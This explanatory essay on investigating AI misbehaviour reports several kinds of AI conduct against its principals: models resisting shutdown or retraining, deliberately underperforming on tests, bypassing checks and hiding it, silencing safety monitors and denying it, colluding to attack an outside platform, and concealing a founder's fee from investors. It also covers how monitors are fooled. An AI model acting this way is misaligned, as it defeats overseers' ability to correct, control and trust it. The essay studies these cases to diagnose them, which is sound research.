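Giving the A7 agent a reason to succeed is one way to change its situation and see how its behavior responds. In 2026, researchers built a general procedure around such changes, for cases where a model has done something alarming and nobody knows why. They first called it model incrimination and later model forensics, which fits better because an investigation may also clear the model.

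### Read the reasoning, then run an experiment

In the method described in *Model Incrimination*, an investigator first reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts, and collects hypotheses about why it acted. The investigator then tests these hypotheses with environment interventions, deliberate changes to the model's instructions or surroundings. The researchers practiced on six environments in which models behaved in concerning ways. They had no independent record of the true causes, so they looked for agreement between separate experiments.

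Just before deleting A7, the agent might have written "Heron looks inactive, so A7 can go", which suggests it missed the renaming. Or it might have written "Tracing the owner of every folder would take too long", which suggests it was avoiding work. Either sentence gives us an explanation to test but doesn't prove it, because a chain of thought isn't always faithful, meaning it may leave out or misstate what led to the action.

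The whistleblowing model mentioned earlier is an example. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company in Myanmar. The company's files included a legal review showing that the company's main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority. Kimi K2.5 added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. When it had to justify its edits, it nearly always cited protecting investors and complying with the law, and it cited ethics 84% of the time. Yet removing the ethically troubling content from the review cut the warning rate to 35%, while removing the legal or investor concerns cut it only to about 55%.

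In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found many behaviors in reasoning models whose causes were hard to predict even from a visible chain of thought. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another model predict which changes to a prompt would alter the behavior. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but rarely connected them. In one tool's output, an explicit statement that one caused the other appeared for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behavior.

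Reading a model's reasoning is still worth the time. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that even a perfect source of yes-or-no answers about the model couldn't replace it, because an investigator has to know which questions to ask.

To test a hypothesis about A7, we have to put the agent back where it was before the deletion, change one thing and let it continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that we need experiments like this to support claims about what in an agent's history made it fail. Someone who only labels finished transcripts can't tell a cause from something that happened to accompany the failure. In one safety benchmark they examined, 84.9% of successful attacks had reached the agent through responses from online services, but 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered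 the attack that way, so the high share of successes doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to such attacks.

Restoring an agent to exactly the state it was in is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots at 24 points in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and once they saved that too, every copy matched the original. A fixed program chose the actions, and the final result never changed, so we don't know how much such differences would affect a language model. For A7, a sensible precaution is to rerun the cleanup many times from the saved point with nothing altered. If the agent deletes the folder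 in only half of those runs, we can learn very little from a single run with a new sentence in its text.

### What each explanation predicts

Investigators can change the situation in at least six ways. The table shows what to expect from three versions of the A7 agent. One missed the renaming, one thought a project "uses" only the files it has open, and one wants space regardless of the damage it causes.

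| Change | Missed the renaming | Misread "uses" | Wants space, whatever the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write "Heron is now Kestrel, which is live" beside A7 | Spares A7 | Deletes A7 | Deletes A7, unless it expects a check |
| Say that protecting live projects matters more than freeing space | Deletes A7, unless it now checks more carefully | Deletes A7 | Deletes A7, unless it gives the instruction enough weight |
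| Ask what a colleague should do with A7 | "Delete it", unless the question prompts the connection | "Delete it" | "Keep it", if it answers honestly |
| Make A7 tiny, so deleting it gains almost nothing | Deletes A7 about as often | Deletes A7 about as often | Deletes A7 less often |
| Offer a way to hide the deletion | Has no reason to use it | Has no reason to use it | May use it |
| Show the agent its instruction, the renaming and the deletion | Wants A7 back | Defends the deletion until someone explains "uses" | Defends the deletion, or backs down only under scrutiny |

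No single row separates all three agents reliably, and the last column contains most of the exceptions.

### Supplying the missing step

Karvonen and colleagues investigated a coding error that is a very clear case of inferential failure. Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than its first input, then adds the second input. Given 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which doesn't affect what the function does, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. Naming the inputs "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not.

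Gemma had all the information it needed to get the range right and nothing to gain from getting it wrong, but it gave the answer the names suggested instead of following the arithmetic. We could test A7 in a similar way by changing the folder's label from "Heron" to "Kestrel". If the deletions stop, the old name probably caused them.

An automated system found this error and ran the experiments. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, picks out unexpected behavior, and has an investigator model try 5 to 15 edits. A complete investigation costs about $1–2, so developers could investigate far more incidents than people could study by hand. The system's explanations may still be partly wrong. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits when they evaluate other methods.

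An intervention is harder to interpret when it also shows the model what someone cares about. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at math in general. It often included material specific to the practice problems, which would not help with new ones. When the researchers made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. They concluded that it had shown poor judgment and had not been gaming the test. That may be right, but the new requirement also made it obvious that someone objected to the shortcut. Renaming a function's inputs would not signal an objection. A follow-up could tell some copies of the model that nobody will read the notes, to see whether they still stop.

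A model may also keep a mistaken belief after being given correct information. Anthropic reported an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. If the A7 agent deletes the folder again after we tell it about Kestrel, we should check whether it took in the information before concluding that it doesn't care.

### Clarifying which instruction comes first

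An agent given two instructions that seem to conflict may follow the wrong one without having any goal of its own. The best-known dispute of this kind is about shutdown. Palisade Research gave models simple problems to solve and warned them that their machine might shut down before they had finished. Some of the models disabled the shutdown mechanism, which looked like self-preservation. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, some of which sometimes resisted, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

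Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's environment and traced its resistance to shutdown to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared when the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority.

This is good evidence against a strong desire to keep running, because a model with that desire would have had as much reason to resist as before. It is weaker evidence against a mild desire. A commenter on the post suggested that the model recognizes that avoiding shutdown would help with many goals, but doesn't think this is a good enough reason to override an explicit instruction. On that view, the new sentence gave the model a stronger reason to comply rather than clearing up a misunderstanding.

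Palisade's own results were less clear-cut. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, the researchers tried increasingly firm wording, ending with a statement that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer instructions reduced the resistance but didn't reliably end it in OpenAI's reasoning models. In the larger set of trials, models were also less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their most important instructions. If the models were simply unsure which instruction had priority, we would expect them to obey it more often there.

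We could learn more by varying whether the shutdown interrupts the task. A model whose only goal is to finish its task should not resist shutdown once the task is done, whereas a model whose goal is to keep running should still resist.

The result was clearer for DeepSeek R1, the model that seemed to fail a math test on purpose. Singh and colleagues gave it a test and a document saying that if it scored above 50%, the developers would not deploy it and would remove its knowledge of arithmetic. R1 sometimes underperformed. When the researchers reversed the rule to penalize low scores, it underperformed in only 5 of 432 runs, which shows that it was capable of passing. In its reasoning, R1 was often confused about whether the user wanted it to do well or badly.

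The researchers tried two ways of removing this confusion without telling R1 to do its best:

- They deleted a sentence from the prompt about seeing whether the model could be deployed, marked the passage about consequences as a comment for developers, and made the document longer, so that the passage looked less like an instruction.
- They moved the passage into a record of past edits. A note explained that the policy still applied, but that the developers had removed it from the document so the model wouldn't see it.

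R1 mostly stopped underperforming in both cases. The second result is especially informative because the threat was still in place. If R1 had been trying to preserve its knowledge of arithmetic, it should have kept failing.

### One shortcut, three tests

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* applies the next three tests to a single behavior. Kimi K2 Thinking was told to make some small changes to a software library, set up an automatic check that runs whenever someone saves changes to the project's history, and then save its own work. The library already contained many errors of the kind the check looks for, so the check blocked the save. Kimi could either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by getting around the check. It got around the check in 13% of runs. In its reasoning, Kimi often remarked on how much work the fixes would be and claimed that its own approach was more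 proper than the user's.

When the researchers described the case to Kimi as another agent's situation, it never said to leave the errors unfixed, so it could work out the right course of action. If Kimi had misunderstood what the user wanted, it should have made the same mistake when judging the other agent's case. This made a misread instruction a much less likely explanation.

The answer doesn't show that Kimi had this conclusion in mind when it took the shortcut, because judging someone else's work is a different task from doing its own. An access table like the one for A7 would list the two tasks in separate rows.

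If Kimi was avoiding work, it should have taken fewer shortcuts when there was less work to avoid. As the researchers reduced the number of errors in the library, the rate of shortcuts fell smoothly. This is the best evidence that Kimi was disposed to avoid effort, because a misunderstanding about whether to fix errors should not depend on how many there are.

However, a longer task gives a model more chances to lose track of its instructions, so some capability failures would also become rarer as the work shrank. To rule this out, we would vary effort and difficulty separately. In the A7 case, we could keep the documents the same and change only the size of the folder. The renaming would be just as easy to miss, so if the agent misses it mainly when the folder is large, the gain is influencing what it does.

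**Looking for concealment.** A model can prefer an easy route without realizing that its user would object. To test whether Kimi knew, the researchers let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the shortcut, and a broad one, which would catch it. A model trying to hide the shortcut should choose the narrow review more often after taking it than after doing the work properly, but Kimi didn't. The researchers concluded that Kimi's laziness was real, but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

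When a model does conceal something, we still have to find out why. In another of Singh and colleagues' environments, DeepSeek R1 took a math test and found a note from a "previous instance" of itself. The previous instance explained that it had made the questions too easy so that nobody could accurately assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. Afterwards the researchers asked R1 whether it had seen anything suspicious, and in 46.9% of runs it said no. R1 had understood that the note was relevant, because when the reason given for the tampering was just fun, it hid the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs.

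R1 often argued in its reasoning that, as the same model, it should stand by what the earlier instance had decided. This seems to explain its lie better than opposition to autonomous weapons does, because the rate of deception fell to 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing developer with the same concern. R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%), which is evidence against another explanation the researchers considered, that R1 simply trusted a note from itself more. Deception also fell substantially when they removed the line "I hope you understand why I did this". R1 had knowingly given a false answer, but for a goal that few investigators would have guessed and that depended heavily on the note's wording.

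### Showing the system its inconsistency

The economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck ran a version of this test on people in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They asked participants which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When a participant's choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the researchers let them reconsider. Many changed their choices to fit the rule, which suggests that the original choices were mistakes by their own standards. Dropping the rule instead would suggest that the choice reflected what the participant wanted.

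We could similarly show the A7 agent its promise to leave live projects alone, the news that Heron is now Kestrel, and the command that deleted the folder. It might ask to restore A7, or it might revise the promise so that the deletion no longer breaks it. But a language model can easily apologize whatever its goal is, so we should put more weight on what it does in the next cleanup, when nobody has mentioned A7.

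Another difficulty in copying this test from people to models is that a model's willingness to admit an error can depend on whether the error is presented as its own. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who took wrong claims in math and logic problems and presented the identical text either as the model's own thought or as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. Models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct the claim explicitly when it wasn't labeled as their own thought. An agent that defends its deletion of A7 may therefore be showing this general tendency rather than any particular attachment to free space.

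Kimi K2 Thinking behaved similarly in a guessing game. It had to find a secret number by asking a program whether each guess was too high or too low, but the program's answers were right only 70% of the time. The program's code revealed which file contained the number, and Kimi read that file in 76.8% of runs. When asked afterwards, it called reading the file legitimate 80% of the time, but it never called the same conduct legitimate when it was presented as someone else's. A reader of the case studies suggested testing descriptions between "you" and "someone else", such as "a different instance of the same model", to see whether the judgment changes suddenly or gradually.

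A model's explanation of its own behavior doesn't seem to deserve special authority. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior. Each model improved, but a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behavior just as well. The training had taught them about a pattern of behavior, and the researchers found no sign that a model could also draw on its own internal state.

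### How the experiments mislead

**Changing the situation can alter two things at once.** Singh and colleagues tested whether Kimi K2 Thinking cheated at the guessing game because it was facing a serious evaluation. When they presented the task as a casual game instead, cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But Kimi's reasoning showed that it now sometimes treated the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which gave it a new reason to look for the file. The effect of the evaluation may therefore have been larger than the 20-point drop.

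**A change can also be incomplete.** The researchers also tried to clear up DeepSeek R1's confusion by telling it that the test was meant to measure its maximum ability. R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs, compared with 6.3% after the two more thorough changes described above. In some runs, it repeated the new sentence and then reasoned that it should answer half the questions wrongly anyway, because it "must avoid being too good at arithmetic to be deployed". An investigator who stopped there could have concluded that R1 understood the user and was defying them. R1's words in those runs do read that way, so they also give some reason to doubt the benign explanation.

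One cause can hide the effect of another. No single change to the investment email stopped Kimi K2.5 from warning investors, and the rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several factors together. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden, with nothing else changed, reduced the warnings only from 65% to 59%, because other factors were still enough to prompt them. After the researchers had removed the ethical and legal triggers and the sign that the email misled investors, the same move reduced the warnings from 19% to 3%.

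Kimi K2.5 added a warning to the email in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, but in 29% when writing to a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. If the ethics of surveillance were its only motive, it should have been at least as willing to warn the regulator as the board. So "it cares about human rights" and "it wants to protect people about to make a financial decision" are both partly right, and choosing one would misrepresent the model. The A7 agent could likewise have overlooked the renaming partly because it was rushing to free space.

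**A change can come too late.** In the guessing game, the first few paragraphs of Kimi K2 Thinking's reasoning, written before it had interacted with the environment, had a large effect on whether it would cheat. It cheated in 96 of 147 runs that started from one opening paragraph and in 63 of 167 that started from another. If we restart the A7 agent just before it issues the command and add a fact about Kestrel, the fact may have no effect only because the agent is already following a plan, so we should also try adding it at the beginning.

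**Finding nothing is weak evidence.** Kimi K2 Thinking didn't try to get a narrower review, but it might have suspected a test, failed to see that the narrow option would help, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up. The researchers admit that they could easily be wrong about this model. They recommend changing our minds very little when a predicted sign of misalignment fails to appear, unless we have good reason to think the experiment would have revealed it. For A7, we could instruct one copy of the agent to hide its deletions and give it the same opportunity. If that copy doesn't take it either, we can't learn much about the original from the test.

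### Is "the model was confused" too easy an answer?

Singh and colleagues originally wrote that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained why both DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3 underperformed. Bronson Schoen, who worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, objected in the comments on *Why did my model do that*. Schoen thinks people accept confusion as an explanation far too readily, and that models will increasingly escape blame because of it.

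Schoen's main evidence came from changing what would happen if o3 scored too well. The model underperformed when a high score would prevent its deployment or make it lose knowledge, but not under other consequences, which served as controls. Singh and colleagues replied that confusion could explain this too. The prompt began by saying that the user wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, so only a threat about deployment would conflict with it and leave the model unsure what to do. Schoen then produced results for prompts without that sentence. In many of them, o3 still underperformed by a statistically significant amount when a high score threatened its deployment or knowledge, and it never did so under the control consequences.

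The reply accepted that these results met the objection. Singh and colleagues had already withdrawn the word "fully" and said they regretted using it. Schoen claims only that a desire to avoid those consequences explains some of o3's underperformance, and he doesn't say how much.

Schoen still disagrees with Singh and colleagues about what it means when a change makes bad behavior stop. The two changes that cleared up R1's confusion also worked on o3. Schoen thinks this is no evidence at all, because some combination of changes would probably stop almost any misbehavior, even in a model deliberately trained to underperform. Singh and colleagues answer that they didn't keep trying changes until one worked. They designed both changes to remove confusion without adding an instruction to perform well, developed them on R1, and then applied them to o3 without adjustment.

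Schoen goes too far in dismissing these results, since a prediction made in advance and confirmed on a second model is some evidence. But he is right that they can't exclude a second motive. The most reasonable reading is that o3 underperformed partly because it was confused and partly to avoid the consequences. For R1, confusion remains the better explanation, in part because its reasoning could be inspected, but nobody in the exchange had yet run Schoen's test of different consequences on it.

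A similar caution applies to other cases that researchers have described as benign. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten such cases, including one in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. Removing an instruction to consider how the situation affected its ability to pursue its goals reduced the blackmail from 86% to 18%. This shows that the instruction caused much of the behavior, but not that the model had misunderstood anything. It also doesn't explain the blackmail that continued without the instruction.

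Most of these investigations ended with a less alarming explanation than they started with. Current models may seldom have the alarming motives, or the methods may be better at clearing models than at catching them. To find out which, researchers need cases where they already know the model's motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a rough attempt to create such cases, using a task in which a model has to pay back a friend. In one version, the model has secret instructions to send the money to an address that differs from the friend's by one letter. In the other, the model pays the friend, and the researchers then edit the record so that the wrong address appears throughout. Both records end with a payment to the wrong person, but a good investigator should find fault with only the first model.

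## Reaching a verdict on real incidents

Investigators of real incidents can rarely run every experiment they want. After several AI agents did serious damage in 2026, investigators had to assess the agents' motives with some of the evidence missing.

### A break-in to learn how a test was scored

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the findings of three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI. Two were from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one was from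 Redwood Research.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Theft was the obvious explanation, and The Decoder described OpenAI's first account in those terms. But within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't obtained the flag in the intended way. For many of them no intended way existed, because their tasks were accidentally impossible.

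Their belief was false, because OpenAI had not set up any such check. This error helps explain the attack but doesn't make it an inferential failure. If someone had corrected the belief, the agents would presumably not have attacked Hugging Face and would have submitted flags they had not earned. An agent that wanted to do the task as set would have reported that it was impossible. METR also found that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, so it counts as misalignment by the knowledge test.

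Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of a passing score, because the results would help the other agents. Wanting to pass doesn't explain this. METR describes a general inclination to help "peers". Some of these agents thought they had already spoiled their own scores, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

This account of motive rests largely on the written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, which the investigators mostly had to analyze with AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They could not query the internal model that did most of the damage, so they could not correct its belief about the scorer and rerun it from the moment before it joined the attack. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the behavior arose in training, which a different-goal explanation should include. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and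 the road ahead* calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which identifies the standard the agents failed to meet but not what goal they were pursuing.

### Instructions read too broadly

On October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was building test tasks from employees' comments in Slack, a workplace chat program. A researcher had told it not to post anything there while it searched. According to *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026), the agent first decided that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then changed its mind and ordered the alerts suppressed. It told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

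The other case, which OpenAI dates to October 6, involved a GPT-6 Astra agent that was copying part of another project. Another agent had told it never to disable the safety monitor. When the Astra agent passed the work to a helper agent, it softened that instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the code they were copying, and both then took the phrase as permission to drop the monitor. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the Astra agent said no.

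According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI suggested that the agents' behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) gives two possible explanations, overzealous instruction-following and a tendency to evade monitoring.

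The softened instruction could explain the behavior as an error, much like the A7 agent's out-of-date list. If this explanation is right, other requirements should also weaken when agents hand them on. OpenAI reported a similar fault in July, when it said that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. But forgetting is a poor explanation for the Sol agent, which considered the right reading of its instruction and then dropped that reading. The Astra agent's denial could have been sincere if it had lost track of the change, but otherwise it was hiding what it had done.

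OpenAI plans to build paired evaluations, rerun agents from the same point and examine their internal activity. A useful pair would use the same instruction and vary only what the agent might silence, such as safety alerts in one version and notices about finished backups in the other. An agent that reads too much into instructions should silence both about equally often, while one that tends to evade monitoring should silence the safety alerts more.

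### The founder's $35,000

Simulated cases are easier to study because researchers can compare many runs. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 work on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder closing his startup. He asked it to tell the investors there was $180,000 to distribute, and it sent notices to all 11.

The company's files listed $142,891 in one account and $74,451 in another, about $217,000 in total. They also listed a $35,000 "consulting fee" to Marcus. The company's lawyer had told him not to send a notice until she approved the figure. One investor wrote back that about $215,000 had seemed right and asked to see the math. GPT-5.5 drafted a reply that attributed the gap to closing costs and reserves and left out the fee. Marcus later said that the line about the fee was left over from a planning exercise and asked GPT-5.5 to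 clean up the file. It replaced the line with a general reserve. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board's minutes to imply that the board had approved the fee.

GPT-5.5 never called any of this fraud. In another run, it refused to send the notice because the $180,000 figure would "materially understate" what the company had to distribute.

When GPT-5.5 sent the notices in the first run, it may not yet have opened the file that listed the fee. If so, it lacked information, and neither of our explanations applies to that step. By the time it drafted the reply, it had read the line about the fee, and an investor had pointed to a gap of about that size. The inference required subtracting $35,000 from $217,000, which is not hard. The neighboring run shows that the model could recognize the problem under some conditions, but not that it did so here. Marcus's story about a planning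 exercise might have given the model an innocent false belief when it edited the file, but the story can't explain the reply, which the model wrote before he told the story.

Indifference to the investors would explain the reply and the edit. But an agent that would do anything Marcus wanted should have rewritten the minutes too. In another run, GPT-5.5 warned the investors from Marcus's laptop after he had told it to stop, so the model isn't indifferent to investors in every run.

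A third possibility is that GPT-5.5 was willing to omit and tidy things on request but not to forge a document, and did not work out what the omissions added up to. This fits the whole run best, but we arrived at it after seeing the run, so we need to test it on a new prediction. We could state beside Marcus's request that the fee accounts for the gap and that the investors don't know about it. If the model then refuses, it had probably missed the connection in the first run. If it still leaves out the fee but refuses to forge even a trivial document, the third explanation gains support. Until someone runs that test, "neither" is only a reasonable guess about the first run.

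Lynch and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 tampered with company records in 13 of 20 runs. The formula we applied to A7 gives that error an incoherence of 0.35, which suggests something between a fixed policy and an occasional accident. But an AI auditor steered each conversation, so some of the variation came from the scenario.

### Three models on the wrong side of a test

Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew this account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

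For the later assessment, Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth by restarting the models partway through, editing their context and observing what changed.

| Model | What its reasoning said | What the researchers added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target is real but part of the exercise | A record showing an established business | Engaged the target about as often (67% of reruns, against 69%) |
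| Claude Opus 4.7 | The same | A notice that access was not permitted | Engaged it in about 23% of reruns, mostly just to read |
| Internal research model | The internet is a simulated copy | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Backed off in every rerun, against 5.5% without the statement |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated | Stronger signs that it was real | Mentioned this far more often, but went ahead about as often |
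| Claude Mythos 5 | The same | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Always dropped its original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of reruns |

The Opus 4.7 incident comes closest to a mistaken inference. The model thought it had permission, and it mostly held back when it saw that it didn't. When the researchers asked who had authorized the attack, it conceded every time that nobody had, so it had the information it needed to work this out. But it raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of reruns. Anthropic calls this recklessness, which seems fair, because the check was easy and an agent that gave proper weight to other people's systems would have made it.

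The internal research model tested at length whether the internet was real and got the answer wrong. When the researchers reran the task with a way to abandon it without penalty, the model quit in every rerun, shortly after its original target went down. A model that wanted to break into other people's systems would have had no reason to quit, so this one looks more like a model with a strong drive to finish a task it could see no way to leave.

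### Reasoning toward a convenient conclusion

Mythos 5 is much harder to judge. In the most serious incident, it published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognized such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

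The model may have made an honest mistake because of its training. Many training environments are simulations, so Anthropic suspects that its models tend to assume they are in one when unsure. But the copies had the same training and mostly got the answer right, so something in the situation must have made the difference. The instructions had said there was no internet access, which would mislead an honest reasoner too.

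The timing makes an innocent mistake seem less likely. When the researchers paused the model just after it had settled on its plan and asked about real-world effects, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that there might be some. That figure fell almost to zero before the model published the package. The model also admitted possible harm more often when told its answer was a private note the operators wouldn't read (27% against 13%). As in Davidson's cases of wishful thinking, what the model was already doing seems to have shaped its conclusion.

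The belief may not have mattered much anyway. When the model was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead in about 45% either way. In our earlier arithmetic, an agent acts when *pL* < *s*, so an agent that stops only when *p* is close to 1 must have an *L* barely larger than *s*. On that reading, Mythos 5 gave only slightly more weight to avoiding harm to outsiders than to finishing its exercise. This is a different goal in our sense, though a much less dramatic one than wanting to cause harm. Other readings are possible, because what a model says about its chances of being wrong may not be the probability that guides it. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns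 earlier, so part of the behavior may come from a tendency to continue what it was already doing.

Convenient reasoning is easier to detect when researchers can reverse which answer is convenient. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an operator's instruction, so the right label was "non-compliant". When told that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When told that the other label would have that consequence, it gave the wrong label in 16.7%. The transcripts were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the change.

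Sometimes the models wrote down the right answer and then knowingly gave the wrong one. Other times they reinterpreted the question, for example by counting a refusal as obedience to some higher instruction. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, but the model gave no usable label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it declined to. The vaguer definition had allowed a convenient reading, but even without that option the model rarely gave the honest label. The researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so these figures don't show how such models label things in general.

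This kind of reasoning can also mislead whoever checks the model's actions. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims about a simulation, and about half when those claims were removed.

### A fact in one part of the system

A model's written reasoning and its internal activity may point to different conclusions about what it knew. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into a written description. In 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning, and in 44 of them the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The tool can invent things, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

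If the result is right, the system contained information that the internet was real while reasoning that it was not. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this possibility "split-brained", meaning that one circuit may drive an action while another represents a negative judgment of it. We could put the two in separate rows of an access table. That would describe what happened well enough, but we still wouldn't know whether to write "knew" in the incident report.

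### When the model may suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, can distort the evidence. The model may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, but it may also behave worse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* mentions Gemini models that recognized which bad action a test was meant to detect and then deliberately took it.

In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 of the 20, it wrote that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, and with so few runs we can't tell whether suspicion made a difference. A model can also suspect a test without saying so in writing. If Gemini thought the scenario was fictional, its sabotage is weaker evidence about what it would do in a real laboratory.

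Anthropic met the same problem when it rebuilt its incidents as simulations. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took at least one severely harmful action in about a third of runs, and only when they had said that the environment was fake. They were right, but Mythos 5 had said the same thing on the real internet. A model's belief that it was in a test may therefore explain what it did without being a good reason to trust it with real systems.

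### Mistakes that would make good excuses

A capable system with a different goal could choose to act on it only when the action would pass for a mistake. Suppose it deletes the folders of live projects just as often as an honest but fallible agent would in the same circumstances. A deletion is then equally probable under both explanations, so by Bayes' theorem it doesn't change the probability of either, and we can't tell them apart by studying the log of that deletion more carefully.

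A pattern across many cases might show whether a system is making honest errors or pursuing a different goal. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends checking whether ambiguous behavior varies with the difficulty of the task, the level of oversight and how much the model could gain. Honest errors should become more common as tasks get harder, while misbehavior passed off as error should be more common where oversight is weak and the gain is large. A careful enough system could hide this pattern by deliberately adding other errors, but those errors would make it achieve less of what it wanted.

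We can't estimate how often this happens from existing lists of incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved some overreach and some deception. No agent in these cases took effective steps to disable monitors or erase the evidence. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't catch or report. An action with a good excuse is also among the least likely to be listed as deliberate.

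### Missing evidence, or nothing to find

Investigators may be unable to reach a verdict because they lack evidence or because there is no fact about which explanation is right. In July, METR lacked evidence because it had no access to OpenAI's internal model. An experiment on that model could have shown what it would do with a correct belief about the scorer.

There are good arguments that some cases are of the second kind. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Mythos 5's answers changed with the wording of the question, and we have no special reason to think any one wording revealed what it "really" thought. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that when models make their work look more successful than it is, the difference between misalignment and lack of capability may be undefined if we look at a single transcript. Lewis,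 too, accepted that several compromises between his principles might do equally well.

However, new evidence has changed verdicts. Anyone who declared in July that there was no fact about Mythos 5's motives would have stopped looking before the experiments that overturned Anthropic's first account. There is also a fact about what a model would do if told the truth, even if nobody can agree on what to call its state of mind. And when the two explanations seem tied, sometimes both causes were at work, as they probably were when o3 underperformed.

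Both sides have a point, because they are partly answering different questions. There is a fact about whether Mythos 5 stops when someone tells it plainly that a host is real, but there may be no further fact about whether it "knew" before that. A practical test is to look for an experiment whose result would favor one explanation over the other. If we can describe one but can't run it, we lack evidence. If the two explanations predict the same behavior and internal activity in every case we can think of, there is probably nothing left to find. Few investigations have got that far, so we should be slow to accept that there is no fact, especially when the claim comes from a company that would rather not have a verdict.

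### Acting without a verdict

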